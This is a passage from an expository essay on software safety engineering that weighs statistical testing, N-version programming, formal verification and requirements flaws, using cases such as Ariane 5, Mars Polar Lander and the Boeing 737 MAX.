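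Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples break the method's rules. A Bernoulli process is a series of independent trials with a constant chance of success, like repeated tosses of one coin. If the date affects the program, the date is an input, and the testers never tried 29 February. About 4,400 tests on dates drawn at random from a four-year cycle would have had a 95 per cent chance of including it. For the counter, Ladkin proposes starting every trial from the same known state, so that nothing carries over from earlier runs.

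Ladkin is right about the mathematics, but testers can sample the dates properly only if they realise that the date matters. Ladkin and Littlewood themselves describe a developer who assured assessors that its software didn't depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Restarting before every trial also limits the result to software that restarts in the same way in service. Daniels and Tudor point out that running a million copies for an hour each does not show that any copy can run for two hours. This weakens the case for dividing a long test among 1,000 machines.

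Failure-free hours from before a change to the program also don't count as evidence for the new version, unless engineers can show that the change doesn't matter. If the radiation explanation for the JetBlue incident is right, years of safe flying with the A320's older flight-control software were poor evidence that the new version was safe.

### Whether software should have a failure probability

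Leveson rejects probabilities for software altogether. Engineers developed the usual risk calculations for hardware, where they could count how often each part broke and combine the figures. She sees no comparable way to determine the probability that software will behave unsafely. Software can also meet its requirements perfectly and still be unsafe, so how often it departs from them doesn't measure how safe it is.

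Ashmore, who works at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, replies that engineers need figures to decide where to spend their effort. In his example, an accident happens if software A and its mechanical backup B both fail, or if a separate part C fails. B has a failure rate of 10^-2 and C a rate of 10^-5. Engineers who have no figure for software often enter a token one, such as 10^-31. A joint failure of A and B then looks practically impossible, so they work on improving C. But if the evidence for A supports only 10^-2, and A and B fail independently, their joint failure rate is 10^-4. That is ten times the rate for C, so the engineers have been working on the wrong part. Even an estimate for A that was ten times too low would have put the joint failure rate level with C's.

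Littlewood and Strigini add that refusing to use numbers doesn't remove the uncertainty. People still have to decide whether one set of development practices gives better protection than another, which depends on how often the resulting systems will have accidents. Littlewood and Strigini accept that there may be no good grounds for confidence before a system enters service, and they think this is useful to know.

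The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. Ashmore defines reliability as acting as the requirements specify, and he says that his testing doesn't cover the case where the requirements are wrong, which is Leveson's main concern. Testers could also apply the arithmetic to hazards, by running the door controller in a simulated train and counting every time a door opened at speed, whatever the requirements said. But they would count only the hazards they had thought of, in the surroundings they had thought to simulate. That may be good enough for a simple shutdown system. For an airliner or a whole railway, it is a serious limitation, and Leveson's objection is stronger.

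### The record of airliners

Daniels and Tudor argue that aviation has managed very well without such numbers. Regulators accept airliner software if its makers follow DO-178B or its successor, DO-178C, which prescribe how to develop and check it. Neither standard requires a measured failure rate. DO-178C explains that methods for predicting software reliability did not give results people could be confident in. Software developed to DO-178B has been in service for nearly 30 years, and Daniels and Tudor count about 27,000 commercial jets in service. They know of no airliner destroyed in passenger service because such software failed to meet its requirements.

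This is strong evidence that the software rarely fails catastrophically. If each of those jets flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would collect 3 billion hours in about 37 years, so its record is nearly long enough to support a claim of 10^-9. But the record combines many programs and versions, so it supports a claim only about their average. The record also leaves out accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were unsafe.

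Littlewood and Strigini agree that the record is "extraordinarily impressive" and that some of these systems may have reached ultra-high reliability. They deny that it shows how to establish this *before* a new aircraft enters service. That would require evidence that most earlier systems reached 10^-9, and that following the standard was the reason. Even then, the number of past successes limits the conclusion. Their 1993 paper gives a formula for this. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a method succeed n times out of n should expect the next success with probability

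(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten successes in a row, this is 11/12, which leaves an 8 per cent chance that the next system will miss its target. That is far too high when the target is one failure in a billion hours. The estimate also doesn't account for how similar the new system is to the old ones, which could make the true chance higher or lower.

### The probability of perfection

Good development practice may support the claim that a program has no bugs. Littlewood and Strigini regard careful reviews and proofs as evidence for this claim, rather than for a particular failure rate, because these methods aim to remove every bug. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) calls a program *perfect* if it will never fail in a specific operating environment. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but for sufficiently simple software it may be reasonable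 to assign a probability that it is.

This helps with long-lived systems. Under the formula t / (t + s), the chance of continued success falls towards zero as s grows. But a program with a 90 per cent chance of being perfect has at least a 90 per cent chance of never failing.

The idea of perfection also makes the Bayesian calculation easier to start. Engineers can seldom say how plausible they find every possible failure rate. With *conservative Bayesian inference*, they state only one or two beliefs and assume the worst about the rest.

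Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a shutdown program is perfect and has no view on how bad it might be otherwise. It then handles 3,000 simulated demands without failing. The remaining 10 per cent could be spread over any failure probabilities, so the method looks for the most damaging choice. A very unreliable program would almost certainly have failed the test, and a very reliable one would do little harm. The worst case lies between them, at a failure probability of about 1 in 3,000. If θ is the prior belief in perfection and n is the number of demands, the probability of failure on the next demand is at most about

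(1 − θ) / (θ × e × n)

where e ≈ 2.718. Here that is about 1 in 73,000. An assessor who started by treating all failure probabilities as equally likely would reach only about 1 in 3,000. The improvement comes from the 90 per cent, however. If the assessor were only 50 per cent sure, the same formula would give about 1 in 8,000.

The method makes the assumptions explicit, but somebody still has to justify them. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting the obvious evidence, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. Zhao acknowledges that some of the results are very conservative.

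Bev Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby applied the idea to systems with two channels. Channel A does the main job and is too complex to be perfect. Channel B is simple, may well be perfect, and only has to bring the system to a safe state if A fails. In general, engineers can't calculate the probability that two programs both fail by multiplying their failure probabilities, because both may fail on the same difficult input. But Littlewood and Rushby showed that multiplying A's probability of failure by the probability that B is imperfect gives an upper limit on the system's probability of failure.

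An example in *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* sets both figures at 10^-3, which gives 10^-6. It then adds 10^-5 for causes that could defeat both channels at once, such as a misunderstanding of the requirements. The British nuclear industry doesn't allow anyone to claim a lower figure for such causes. The total is 1.1 × 10^-5, nearly all of it from the shared causes. Even if engineers tested A until its failure probability was a thousand times lower, the total would fall only to about 10^-5.

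## Whether proof or redundant versions can replace testing

Majority voting between computers protects an aircraft from burnt-out parts and corrupted memory. It does not protect against bugs when the computers all run copies of the same program, because every copy fails on the same inputs. In the late 1970s Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis, at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), proposed *N-version programming* to address this. Separate teams write N versions of a program from the same requirements. All the versions run on the same inputs, and a voter passes on the majority answer.

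The appeal is in the arithmetic. Suppose that three versions each fail once in a million runs. At one run a second, testers need about 35 days without a failure to support that figure with 95 per cent confidence. The voted system fails only when at least two versions fail on the same run. If they fail independently, any one pair does so with probability p × p, and three versions make three pairs, so

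probability of failure per run ≈ 3p^2 = 3 × 10^-12

Butler and Finelli calculated that a system of three versions that fail independently would fail about 10^-8 times an hour, which counts as ultra-high reliability. Testing a single program to that level would take more than 30,000 years. But they also calculated that if the versions don't fail independently, the same three could form a system that never fails or one that fails about once in 100 hours.

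### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They suspected that people make the same mistakes on hard problems even when working separately.

Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points and checks 15 conditions, such as whether some of the points fit inside a circle of a given size. It then decides whether to launch an interceptor. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out mistakes that several students shared. All 27 programs then ran on the same million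 inputs. Knight and Leveson compared the 241 yes-or-no results of each run with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time. If the failures had been independent, about 127 of the million inputs would have made two or more programs fail, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, and two of those inputs each made eight programs fail. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

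Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but a computer rounds its numbers, and in borderline cases the rounding changed the answer. More than one student checked for three points on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them was zero, and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Two programs with this mistake failed 231 and 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second failed.

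David Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown in 1985 how much it matters that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the proportion of all possible versions that fail on a given input. Two versions chosen at random then both fail on it with probability θ^2, and over all inputs

P(both fail) = average of θ^2 = (average of θ)^2 + variance of θ

If two versions failed independently, the chance of both failing on an input would be the square of the chance that one fails. The variance in difficulty across inputs adds to that chance, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that one input in 1,000 makes half of all versions fail, and the other inputs make none fail. A single version then fails with probability 0.0005. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together with probability 2.5 × 10^-7, but the true probability is 2.5 × 10^-4, a thousand times higher.

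### The dispute and the repetitions

Avizienis and three of his former students rejected the result. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The critics thought the students had followed no proper development process and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also thought a six-page specification and a few hundred lines of code left little room for diversity. In their own later study at UCLA, teams of two worked from a 64-page specification, and the critics reported that identical mistakes were rare.

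Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical mistakes is the wrong measure, because different bugs in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. Many bugs in their experiment had done so. They found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested independence. Its long specification also prescribed the algorithms, which made the versions more alike. The 200 tests only decided which programs entered Knight and Leveson's experiment, and the students had already tested their own work.

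Knight and Leveson's best answer to their critics was that another experiment had found the same thing. A team led by Eckhardt at NASA, which included one of the critics, collected 20 programs from four universities. It used a method close to UCLA's and also had to reject the assumption that the programs failed independently. The critics were right that the programs were small and written by students, but the same was true of the UCLA studies. Knight and Leveson had limited their 1986 conclusion to the program they tested.

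Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI coding agents instead of human programmers, using 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Out of a million inputs, 429 made two or more of these 48 programs fail, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

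Using different languages hardly helped. According to Shape of Code, 426 inputs caused at least two Pascal versions to fail, and the count was 424 for both Python and Rust. At least 416 of the 429 inputs must have caused multiple versions to fail in each of the three languages. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to places where the specification is hard or ambiguous. Knight and Leveson had thought that none of their shared failures came from ambiguity in that specification.

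Voting still reduced failures in each experiment.

| Experiment | Versions | One version's average failure rate | Three voting versions' average failure rate | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | about 18 times |
| NASA | 20 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 30 times |
| Ron and colleagues | 48 | 0.00039 | 0.00013 | 3 times |

These gains are useful, but far smaller than they would be if the versions failed independently. For the 1986 programs, 3p^2 would have been about 0.0000015, and the measured rate was 27 times higher.

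Ron and colleagues are more enthusiastic, because 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios of AI-written programs made no mistake in a million tests. But the other 5,452 trios must have failed about 416 times each on average to produce the overall figure. A single version failed 387 times on average, so a buyer who ended up with one of these trios would have gained nothing from the vote. Anyone with an oracle good enough to pick out a flawless trio could also use it to look for a flawless single version.

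### Why independence can't be tested

Professional teams might produce better programs that fail independently, but nobody could establish this at the level of reliability that airliners need. Butler and Finelli suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together at a rate of around 10^-10 an hour. If the true rate were 10^-7, testers who ran the system for 100 years would most likely never see a joint failure. They might then conclude that the versions were independent and claim a reliability hundreds of times too high.

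An experiment can therefore refute independence for fairly unreliable programs, as Knight and Leveson's did, but it can't confirm independence for ultra-reliable ones.

### Redundancy in flight

Redundancy also needs extra logic to compare the channels and choose between them. Mackall (1988), in *Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System*, describes flight tests of the AFTI F-16, an experimental fighter with three digital flight-control channels and an analogue backup. The flight-control computers had no confirmed hardware failures in flight. The comparisons between channels revealed one real fault, a pushed-back pin in the wiring, and raised fifteen false alarms because of flaws in the design.

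The three computers ran unsynchronised, so they sampled their sensors at slightly different moments and could reach different results when nothing was broken. On flight 44, small differences in air data made them start a calculation from different values. Their outputs drifted apart until each computer classified the other two as failed, and the aircraft flew home on a single digital channel. The engineers had seen three earlier warnings of single failures and had accepted the risk of a multiple failure. The specification limited the probability of losing control, but Mackall notes that the limit covered only hardware and was based on the assumption that the system would detect failures accurately.

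The European rocket Ariane 5 had a simpler problem, because its backup was a copy. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, it veered off course about 37 seconds after ignition and broke up. Two units measured its position and motion, one active and one on standby, and both ran the same software, which came from the older Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and a number that depended on this speed became too large for the 16 bits that the program allowed for it. The active unit shut down. The main computer couldn't switch to the standby unit, which had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

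The official inquiry into the Ariane 5 failure found that the designers had prepared only for random hardware failures. Shutting down a worn-out part and switching to a spare makes sense. A backup with separately written software might have saved the rocket, because the programmers had protected four of seven similar numbers against overflow, and another team might also have protected the one that overflowed. But the requirements for the units left out Ariane 5's trajectory, so both teams would have lacked the information they needed to see that this number could overflow.

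Running different versions of a program is most useful when the system can respond to any disagreement by entering a safe state. Knight and Leveson give the example of railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, which turned red if two programs running side by side produced different results. The Airbus A310 used a similar arrangement for the slats and flaps on its wings. If the results of the two programs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected, and the crew could use backup procedures to land without it. Such a system doesn't need a majority vote, and it becomes dangerous only when both programs give nearly the same wrong answer or when stopping is itself unsafe, as it would be for an aircraft's main flight controls in flight.

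### How a proof covers every case

*Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a program, or a model of it, satisfies a stated property in all cases. A tiny model of a train shows how a proof can cover cases that nobody has run. The train is either stopped or moving, and its door is either open or closed. It starts out stopped, with the door closed, and four things can happen:

- a stopped train opens its door
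- an open door closes
- a stopped train starts moving
- a moving train stops

The property to prove is that the door is never open while the train is moving.

A *model checker* is a program that works out every state the model can reach. From the starting state, the train can open its door or move off. If it opens the door and then moves off, it reaches the forbidden state, and the model checker prints this route as a counterexample. If the designer changes the third rule so that a stopped train can start only with its door closed, the model has three reachable states: stopped with the door closed, stopped with the door open, and moving with the door closed. Every event leads from one of these states to another of them, so the train can never reach the forbidden state of moving with the door open, however long it runs and in whatever order the events come.

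*Theorem proving* reaches the same conclusion without listing the states. The property holds at the start, and each of the four rules preserves it. The door can open only when the train is stopped, the train can start only when the door is closed, and neither closing the door nor stopping the train can break the property. By induction, the property holds after any number of events. The argument also works for a train with any number of doors, whereas each extra door doubles the number of possible states. People usually supply the difficult steps, and a program called a *proof assistant*, such as Isabelle or Lean, checks every step.

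### Verified programs and their bugs

Researchers have verified useful programs. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Sydney completed a proof that the 8,700 lines of C code in seL4 meet their specification. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, which keeps the other programs on a computer from interfering with each other. Early use of the kernel had exposed 16 defects before the proof of the code began in earnest, and the proof exposed another 144. The comparison is uneven because the proof took far more effort than the testing, but it shows how many defects can remain in code that already seems to work.

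The proof of seL4 assumed that the compiler, some low-level code and the processor were correct. A later proof removed the need to trust the compiler. In 2018, researchers announced Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory. The seL4 proof remained valid for the processor it described, but the real processors behaved differently, and the developers had to add a countermeasure.

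CompCert is a compiler that translates C code into machine instructions, and its main part has been proved to preserve the program's meaning. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported testing several C compilers on randomly generated programs. They found more than 325 bugs, and every compiler produced wrong code at least once. CompCert's few wrong-code errors were outside the part the proof covered. After the developers fixed them, further testing, which used about six years of processor time, revealed no more. Another bug arose because CompCert's description of one processor left out the maximum size of a number in an instruction.

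In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems that spread their work over several computers. Most of these bugs were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where one side relied on something the other didn't guarantee. They found none in the protocols the proofs covered.

This is a very good record for proof, and testers can use it to decide where to look, but it isn't a measured failure rate. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can show whether proof or redundant versions protect better at ultra-high reliability, so engineers have to choose by other kinds of reasoning.

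### Two formal models

Leveson has a different objection, which would apply even if the proofs covered every line of code and every processor. In her 2020 column, which egdaylight quotes, she wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". One model describes the program and the other describes its requirements. If the requirements are unsafe, a correct proof shows that the program is unsafe in the same way. She added that complex physical systems have no complete mathematical models.

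The model of the train illustrates her point. It includes the fact "the train is stopped", but a real controller has only the reading from its speed sensor. Suppose the sensor counts wheel turns. If the wheels lock while the train slides along icy rails, the sensor reads zero, the program treats the train as stopped, and the door can open. The proof contains no mistake, but the designer did not include ice in the model.

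Tony Hoare, who in the 1960s laid much of the groundwork for proving programs correct, came to a similar view. In a 1996 talk he recalled that researchers in formal methods, of whom he called himself the most mistaken, had expected programmers to welcome their help as software became larger and more critical. He said that programs had grown well beyond what proof could comfortably handle, and that there had been many failures, but that these had "nearly always been attributable to inadequate analysis of requirements or inadequate management control".

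Hoare's judgement rested on experience rather than a count of failures, and it fits accidents better than attacks. Since 1996, intruders have learned to exploit coding errors that would seldom cause trouble by chance, and Microsoft reported in 2019 that about 70 per cent of its security flaws came from mistakes in handling memory. Proof can rule out such mistakes, which is one reason armed forces have paid for work on seL4.

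Defenders of formal methods can also reply that nothing confines a proof to the program's own requirements. Daniel Jackson, whose doubts about test coverage came up earlier, recommends starting from the properties that matter in the world and writing down what each one assumes about the surroundings. For the train, the argument would have three parts:

1. Assumption: the sensor reads zero only when the train is stopped.
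2. Program: the door opens only when the sensor reads zero.
3. Property: the door opens only when the train is stopped.

A proof shows that the third statement follows from the other two. The proof concerns a hazard, and it also puts the weak point in writing, where a brake engineer may see it and ask about ice. Leveson's work supports part of this reply. In the 1990s she and her colleagues wrote a formal specification for TCAS II, a system that warns airline pilots of collisions. She and Mats Heimdahl used automated analysis to look for contradictions and missing cases in the specification.

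So engineers can learn more from comparing two models than the word "only" suggests, especially before anyone has written the code. But somebody still has to think of the hazard and check the assumption against real wheels and rails. Leveson worries that formal languages make this harder, because the brake engineer may not be able to read them. How readable they are depends on the language, and her group designed the one for TCAS II so that pilots and engineers could review it.

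### Proofs written by AI

The other obstacle has been the amount of work a proof takes. The proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years, or roughly half a working day for each line of code. AI models have begun to reduce that work. They suit the job because a proof assistant rejects any invalid step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof.

For *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs proved to meet them. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, and on 27 per cent in Lean, where the models must write out more of it. Most of the tasks were far smaller than an operating-system kernel. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, used the AI model Claude to rewrite the popular compression library zlib in Lean, with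 a proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original.

Kiran Gopinathan then ran more than 100 million generated inputs through this library. He found no memory errors in the verified code, but he found one in the software that runs Lean programs, and a way to crash a part of the library that had no proof. Both faults were outside the proof, as the faults found with CompCert had been. If proofs took less work, engineers could verify layers that they now take on trust, leaving less of the software unproven.

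They could also model more of a train, including its sensors, its brakes and the state of the rails, and try many versions of the rules before building anything. That would help with the gap between model and world that concerns Leveson, but someone would still have to decide what to prove. The theorem about compression, for example, would also hold for a program that saved every file unchanged. Users would notice that their files hadn't shrunk, but a missing rule about smoke between stations might go unnoticed until the first fire.

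## Why software that meets its requirements can still cause accidents

A chemical plant may make its product on schedule for years while releasing toxic material into the surrounding area. Leveson uses this example to show that a whole system, not just one of its parts, can be reliable but unsafe. The plant is reliable because it fulfils its purpose of making chemicals. Preventing toxic releases is a *constraint*, a limit on how the plant may pursue that purpose. If the requirements omit this constraint, the releases don't count against the plant's reliability.

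A system can also be unreliable and safe, like the door controller whose two-button flaw only kept passengers waiting at a platform. Leveson gives the example of human operators, who are unreliable in the engineering sense when they don't follow the prescribed procedure. Some have prevented accidents by departing from a procedure that was wrong for the situation. She cites the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident as a case where operators followed their instructions, with bad results.

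Reliability and safety sometimes conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but the pressure is higher when it does burst, so it may do more damage. Whether the tank is less safe overall depends on the size of both changes. If it bursts a tenth as often and does five times the damage, the expected harm is halved. Nuclear weapons are a clearer case, because the best protections against accidental detonation also make a weapon less likely to detonate when someone orders it to.

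Whether a component is safe depends on the system around it. The automatic door, for example, was safe in a building but lethal on a train. Leveson calls an accident a *component interaction accident* when every component meets its requirements but the combination is unsafe.

### The batch reactor

Leveson's simplest example, from a 1982 account by the chemical safety expert Trevor Kletz, is an accident at a chemical plant in England. The plant had a batch reactor, which makes chemicals one load at a time. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst, which drives the reaction, and the flow of cooling water to a condenser, which carries heat away. The programmers were told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm.

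1. The computer added catalyst to the reactor.
2. It started to increase the flow of cooling water.
3. A signal arrived that the oil in a gearbox was low.
4. The computer sounded the alarm and left the water at its low setting.
5. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the air.

Leaving the controls alone is a sensible rule when a plant is running steadily, because it gives the operators time to investigate, but it is dangerous when the reaction has started and the cooling has not caught up. According to Leveson, nobody had told the software engineers to open the water valve before the catalyst valve, and they apparently thought the order didn't matter. If the water had already been flowing fully, the rule would probably have done no harm.

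In an early account hosted by IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, the accident is a warning against treating a computer as a black box that will do what people want even if they don't understand it. The engineers needed to know what "leave everything as it was" would mean at each step of a batch. The computer would have passed a test against its requirements, but a tester with a simulated reactor could have sent the low-oil signal at every step and watched the temperature.

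### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander was due to land near the planet's south pole on 3 December 1999, but nobody heard from it after it turned to enter the atmosphere. To save money, the project had decided not to transmit data during the descent, so investigators had to rely on the design and on ground tests. A review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) said in its 2000 report, *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, that the software had probably shut down the descent engines too early. The board had little doubt about this, but SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists six other explanations that the board found plausible, including damage to the heat shield from a micrometeoroid.

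Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software therefore read the sensors 100 times a second and treated two consecutive "touchdown" readings from any one leg as a landing.

The legs unfolded at a height of about 1,500 metres, and the jolt usually made the sensors give a false signal for between 5 and 33 milliseconds. Any signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to cover two readings. The JPL board worked out what would have happened next:

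1. A leg unfolded, its sensor gave two false readings, and the software recorded a touchdown.
2. The sensor went back to reading "no contact", but the record of a touchdown stayed in memory.
3. At 40 metres, the software checked whether any sensor was stuck on. None was, so it treated them all as healthy.
4. It then found the old record and shut down the engines.

The lander would have fallen the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, or 80 kilometres an hour. Engineers fixed the problem for the next lander by adding one line of code that cleared the old record.

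Leveson says that the legs and the software both performed as their requirements specified. The software did meet the software requirements that the programmers worked from, but it violated the system requirements for the whole spacecraft, so whether it "failed" depends on which set is used to judge it. The system requirements prohibited the software from using the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a height that the project later raised to 40 metres. JPL found that this rule was left out when the system requirements were turned into software requirements. The original rule also didn't explain that its purpose was to guard against false signals.

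A properly run test could have found the problem. In June 1997, a test of a landing leg produced the false signals, but the engineer responsible for the sensors wasn't at the review of the touchdown code two weeks later. In June 1998, engineers unfolded the legs of the actual spacecraft with the touchdown software running. Because of a mistake in a drawing, the sensors were wired wrongly, so the software received no signals. Technicians fixed the wiring and pushed up on the footpads by hand, and the software correctly detected a touchdown, but nobody repeated the unfolding test.

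The board thought repeating the test might have revealed the fault. This was not certain, because the result depended on how long each false signal lasted. Engineers later unfolded the next lander's legs twice in a cold vacuum chamber, and each time at least one signal was long enough to stop the engines. Thomas Young, who led a separate review of NASA's Mars programme, told reporters that the underlying cause was "inadequate software design and systems tests", according to Spaceflight Now.

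Tests of the touchdown code by itself had little chance of finding the fault, because they checked only whether the code met the software requirements. In the leg test, anyone watching could see, without consulting the requirements, that the engines shouldn't stop while the lander was still in the air. So Leveson's objection to testing is strong when engineers judge the results against the requirements, and weaker when they run the real parts together and look for harm. But the second kind of test depends on someone running the right parts in the right order. JPL's board later reported that a team there had listed premature shutdown as a possible failure before the landing, but that a description of the software's design and testing had reassured them. The fault came to light by chance, when an engineer testing the next lander pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and saw the engines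 shut down anyway.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Boeing had given the MAX larger engines than earlier models and mounted them further forward, which made the nose tend to rise more at steep angles. Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s.

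MCAS relied on the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the angle was too high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS was required to tilt the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees in just under ten seconds. If a pilot used the trim switches to reverse the movement and the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS moved the tail again. The aircraft had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.

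On the Lion Air flight, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain kept countering it until he handed control to the first officer, who couldn't hold the aircraft up. On the Ethiopian flight, one sensor's reading jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after take-off, and MCAS again pushed the nose down.

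Boeing's design also depended on the pilots. Its safety assessment assumed they would recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and correct it within seconds. In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail, without simulating the broken sensor. A broken sensor also shakes the control column and sets off warnings about speed and altitude. The Lion Air crew had to deal with all of this at once, whereas the test pilots had only the tail movement to correct. Indonesia's investigators concluded that relying on one sensor had met the certification requirements, and that it had seemed acceptable because of these wrong assumptions about pilots.

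By the strict definition, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes were not component interaction accidents, because a sensor gave false readings in each. But airliner designers have to expect sensors to fail sometimes. The MCAS software met its requirements, which allowed a false reading from one sensor to move the tail repeatedly, so even code without errors would have done the same.

The Lion Air accident fits Leveson's argument well, but it also involved other software on the MAX that did not meet its requirements. Boeing had specified an alert to tell pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed. The display software showed it only on aircraft whose owners had bought an optional gauge, which the Lion Air aircraft didn't have. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017 and left the fix for a later update. The Indonesian report lists the missing alert as a contributing factor.

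### Correct software that is unsafe

Leveson lists three ways in which software can be correct and still unsafe. In *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems*, she illustrates the first two with examples from military aircraft.

- The requirements ask for something unsafe. One program kept an aircraft level by balancing the release of its bombs and empty fuel tanks. It would release them even when the aircraft was upside down, so that they dented the wing and rolled off.
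- The requirements leave out something that safety depends on. A test pilot in an F-16 on the runway gave the command to raise the landing gear, and the computer raised it. The software should have checked whether there was weight on the wheels.
- The software does something that the requirements don't mention. For example, a programmer might give a train's door controller a maintenance command that opens every door, and forget to remove it. Testers who worked from the requirements would have no reason to try it.

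The first two overlap. The reactor's rule about faults was unsafe as written, but one could also say it lacked an exception for the start of a batch.

Leveson traces many such flaws to an extra step that computers added to engineering. An expert on autopilots used to design the autopilot. Now the expert describes it to a software engineer, who writes the detailed design but may know little about flying. The expert may leave out details that seem too obvious to mention. Putting both people on the same team helps, but Leveson thinks the worst problems arise when *nobody* understands what the software should do.

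Her former student Matt Jaffe proposed a definition of when requirements are complete. They must be sufficient to distinguish the desired program from any undesired program that someone might write. If S is the set of all programs that satisfy the requirements, and D is the set of all programs that behave as desired, the requirements are complete when

S ⊆ D

Requirements are complete only if every program that satisfies them is one that people want. On Mars Polar Lander, the program satisfied the software requirements with or without the extra line, but only one version could be relied on to land. The requirements were therefore incomplete, and no test based on them alone could have distinguished the two versions.

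Jaffe's definition of completeness explains what is wrong with a requirements document once someone has thought of a harmful program that satisfies it. It doesn't help anyone find that program, because nobody can write out D in advance. It also can't help when engineers want the wrong thing. MCAS did what its designers wanted at the time, so its requirements could have been complete in Jaffe's sense and still unsafe.

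### The curse of flexibility

Adding functions to software requires no extra parts, so little keeps a design simple enough to understand. Leveson calls this the *curse of flexibility*. The limit on a design is now how much complexity people can follow, and developers have no obvious point at which to stop adding to a program.

The first version of MCAS, for example, worked only at high speed, acted only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and could move the tail by about 0.6 degrees. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition because the force would be too weak there, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS still used only one angle-of-attack sensor. A mechanical device would have needed a new design to make the same change, which might have led more people to review it.

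But the same flexibility let Boeing repair MCAS on aircraft it had already built. The revised version compares both sensors and acts only once each time the angle of attack gets too high.

### Whether requirements cause nearly all software accidents

Leveson wrote in 2011 that nearly all the serious accidents involving software in the previous 20 years came from flaws in the requirements, not from coding errors. She gives examples but doesn't list the accidents, so readers can't check the proportion. Her hard data come from software engineer Robyn Lutz's study of two spacecraft.

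Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined 387 errors that engineers had found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo probes. She classified 209 of them (54 per cent), 87 from Voyager and 122 from Galileo, as safety-related because their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. These errors came most often from differences between the written requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the spacecraft.

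Lutz's data are useful evidence, but they don't show what causes accidents. Both probes were JPL projects, so the results may reflect how one organisation worked. Programmers also usually test each module by itself before integration testing, which removes many coding errors. Requirements errors would therefore make up a large share of what was left, even if the programmers had originally made far more coding errors. This partly supports Leveson's case, because accidents come from the errors that remain. But the engineers found these errors by testing, before they could cause a loss, so the data also show that system tests can reveal flawed requirements.

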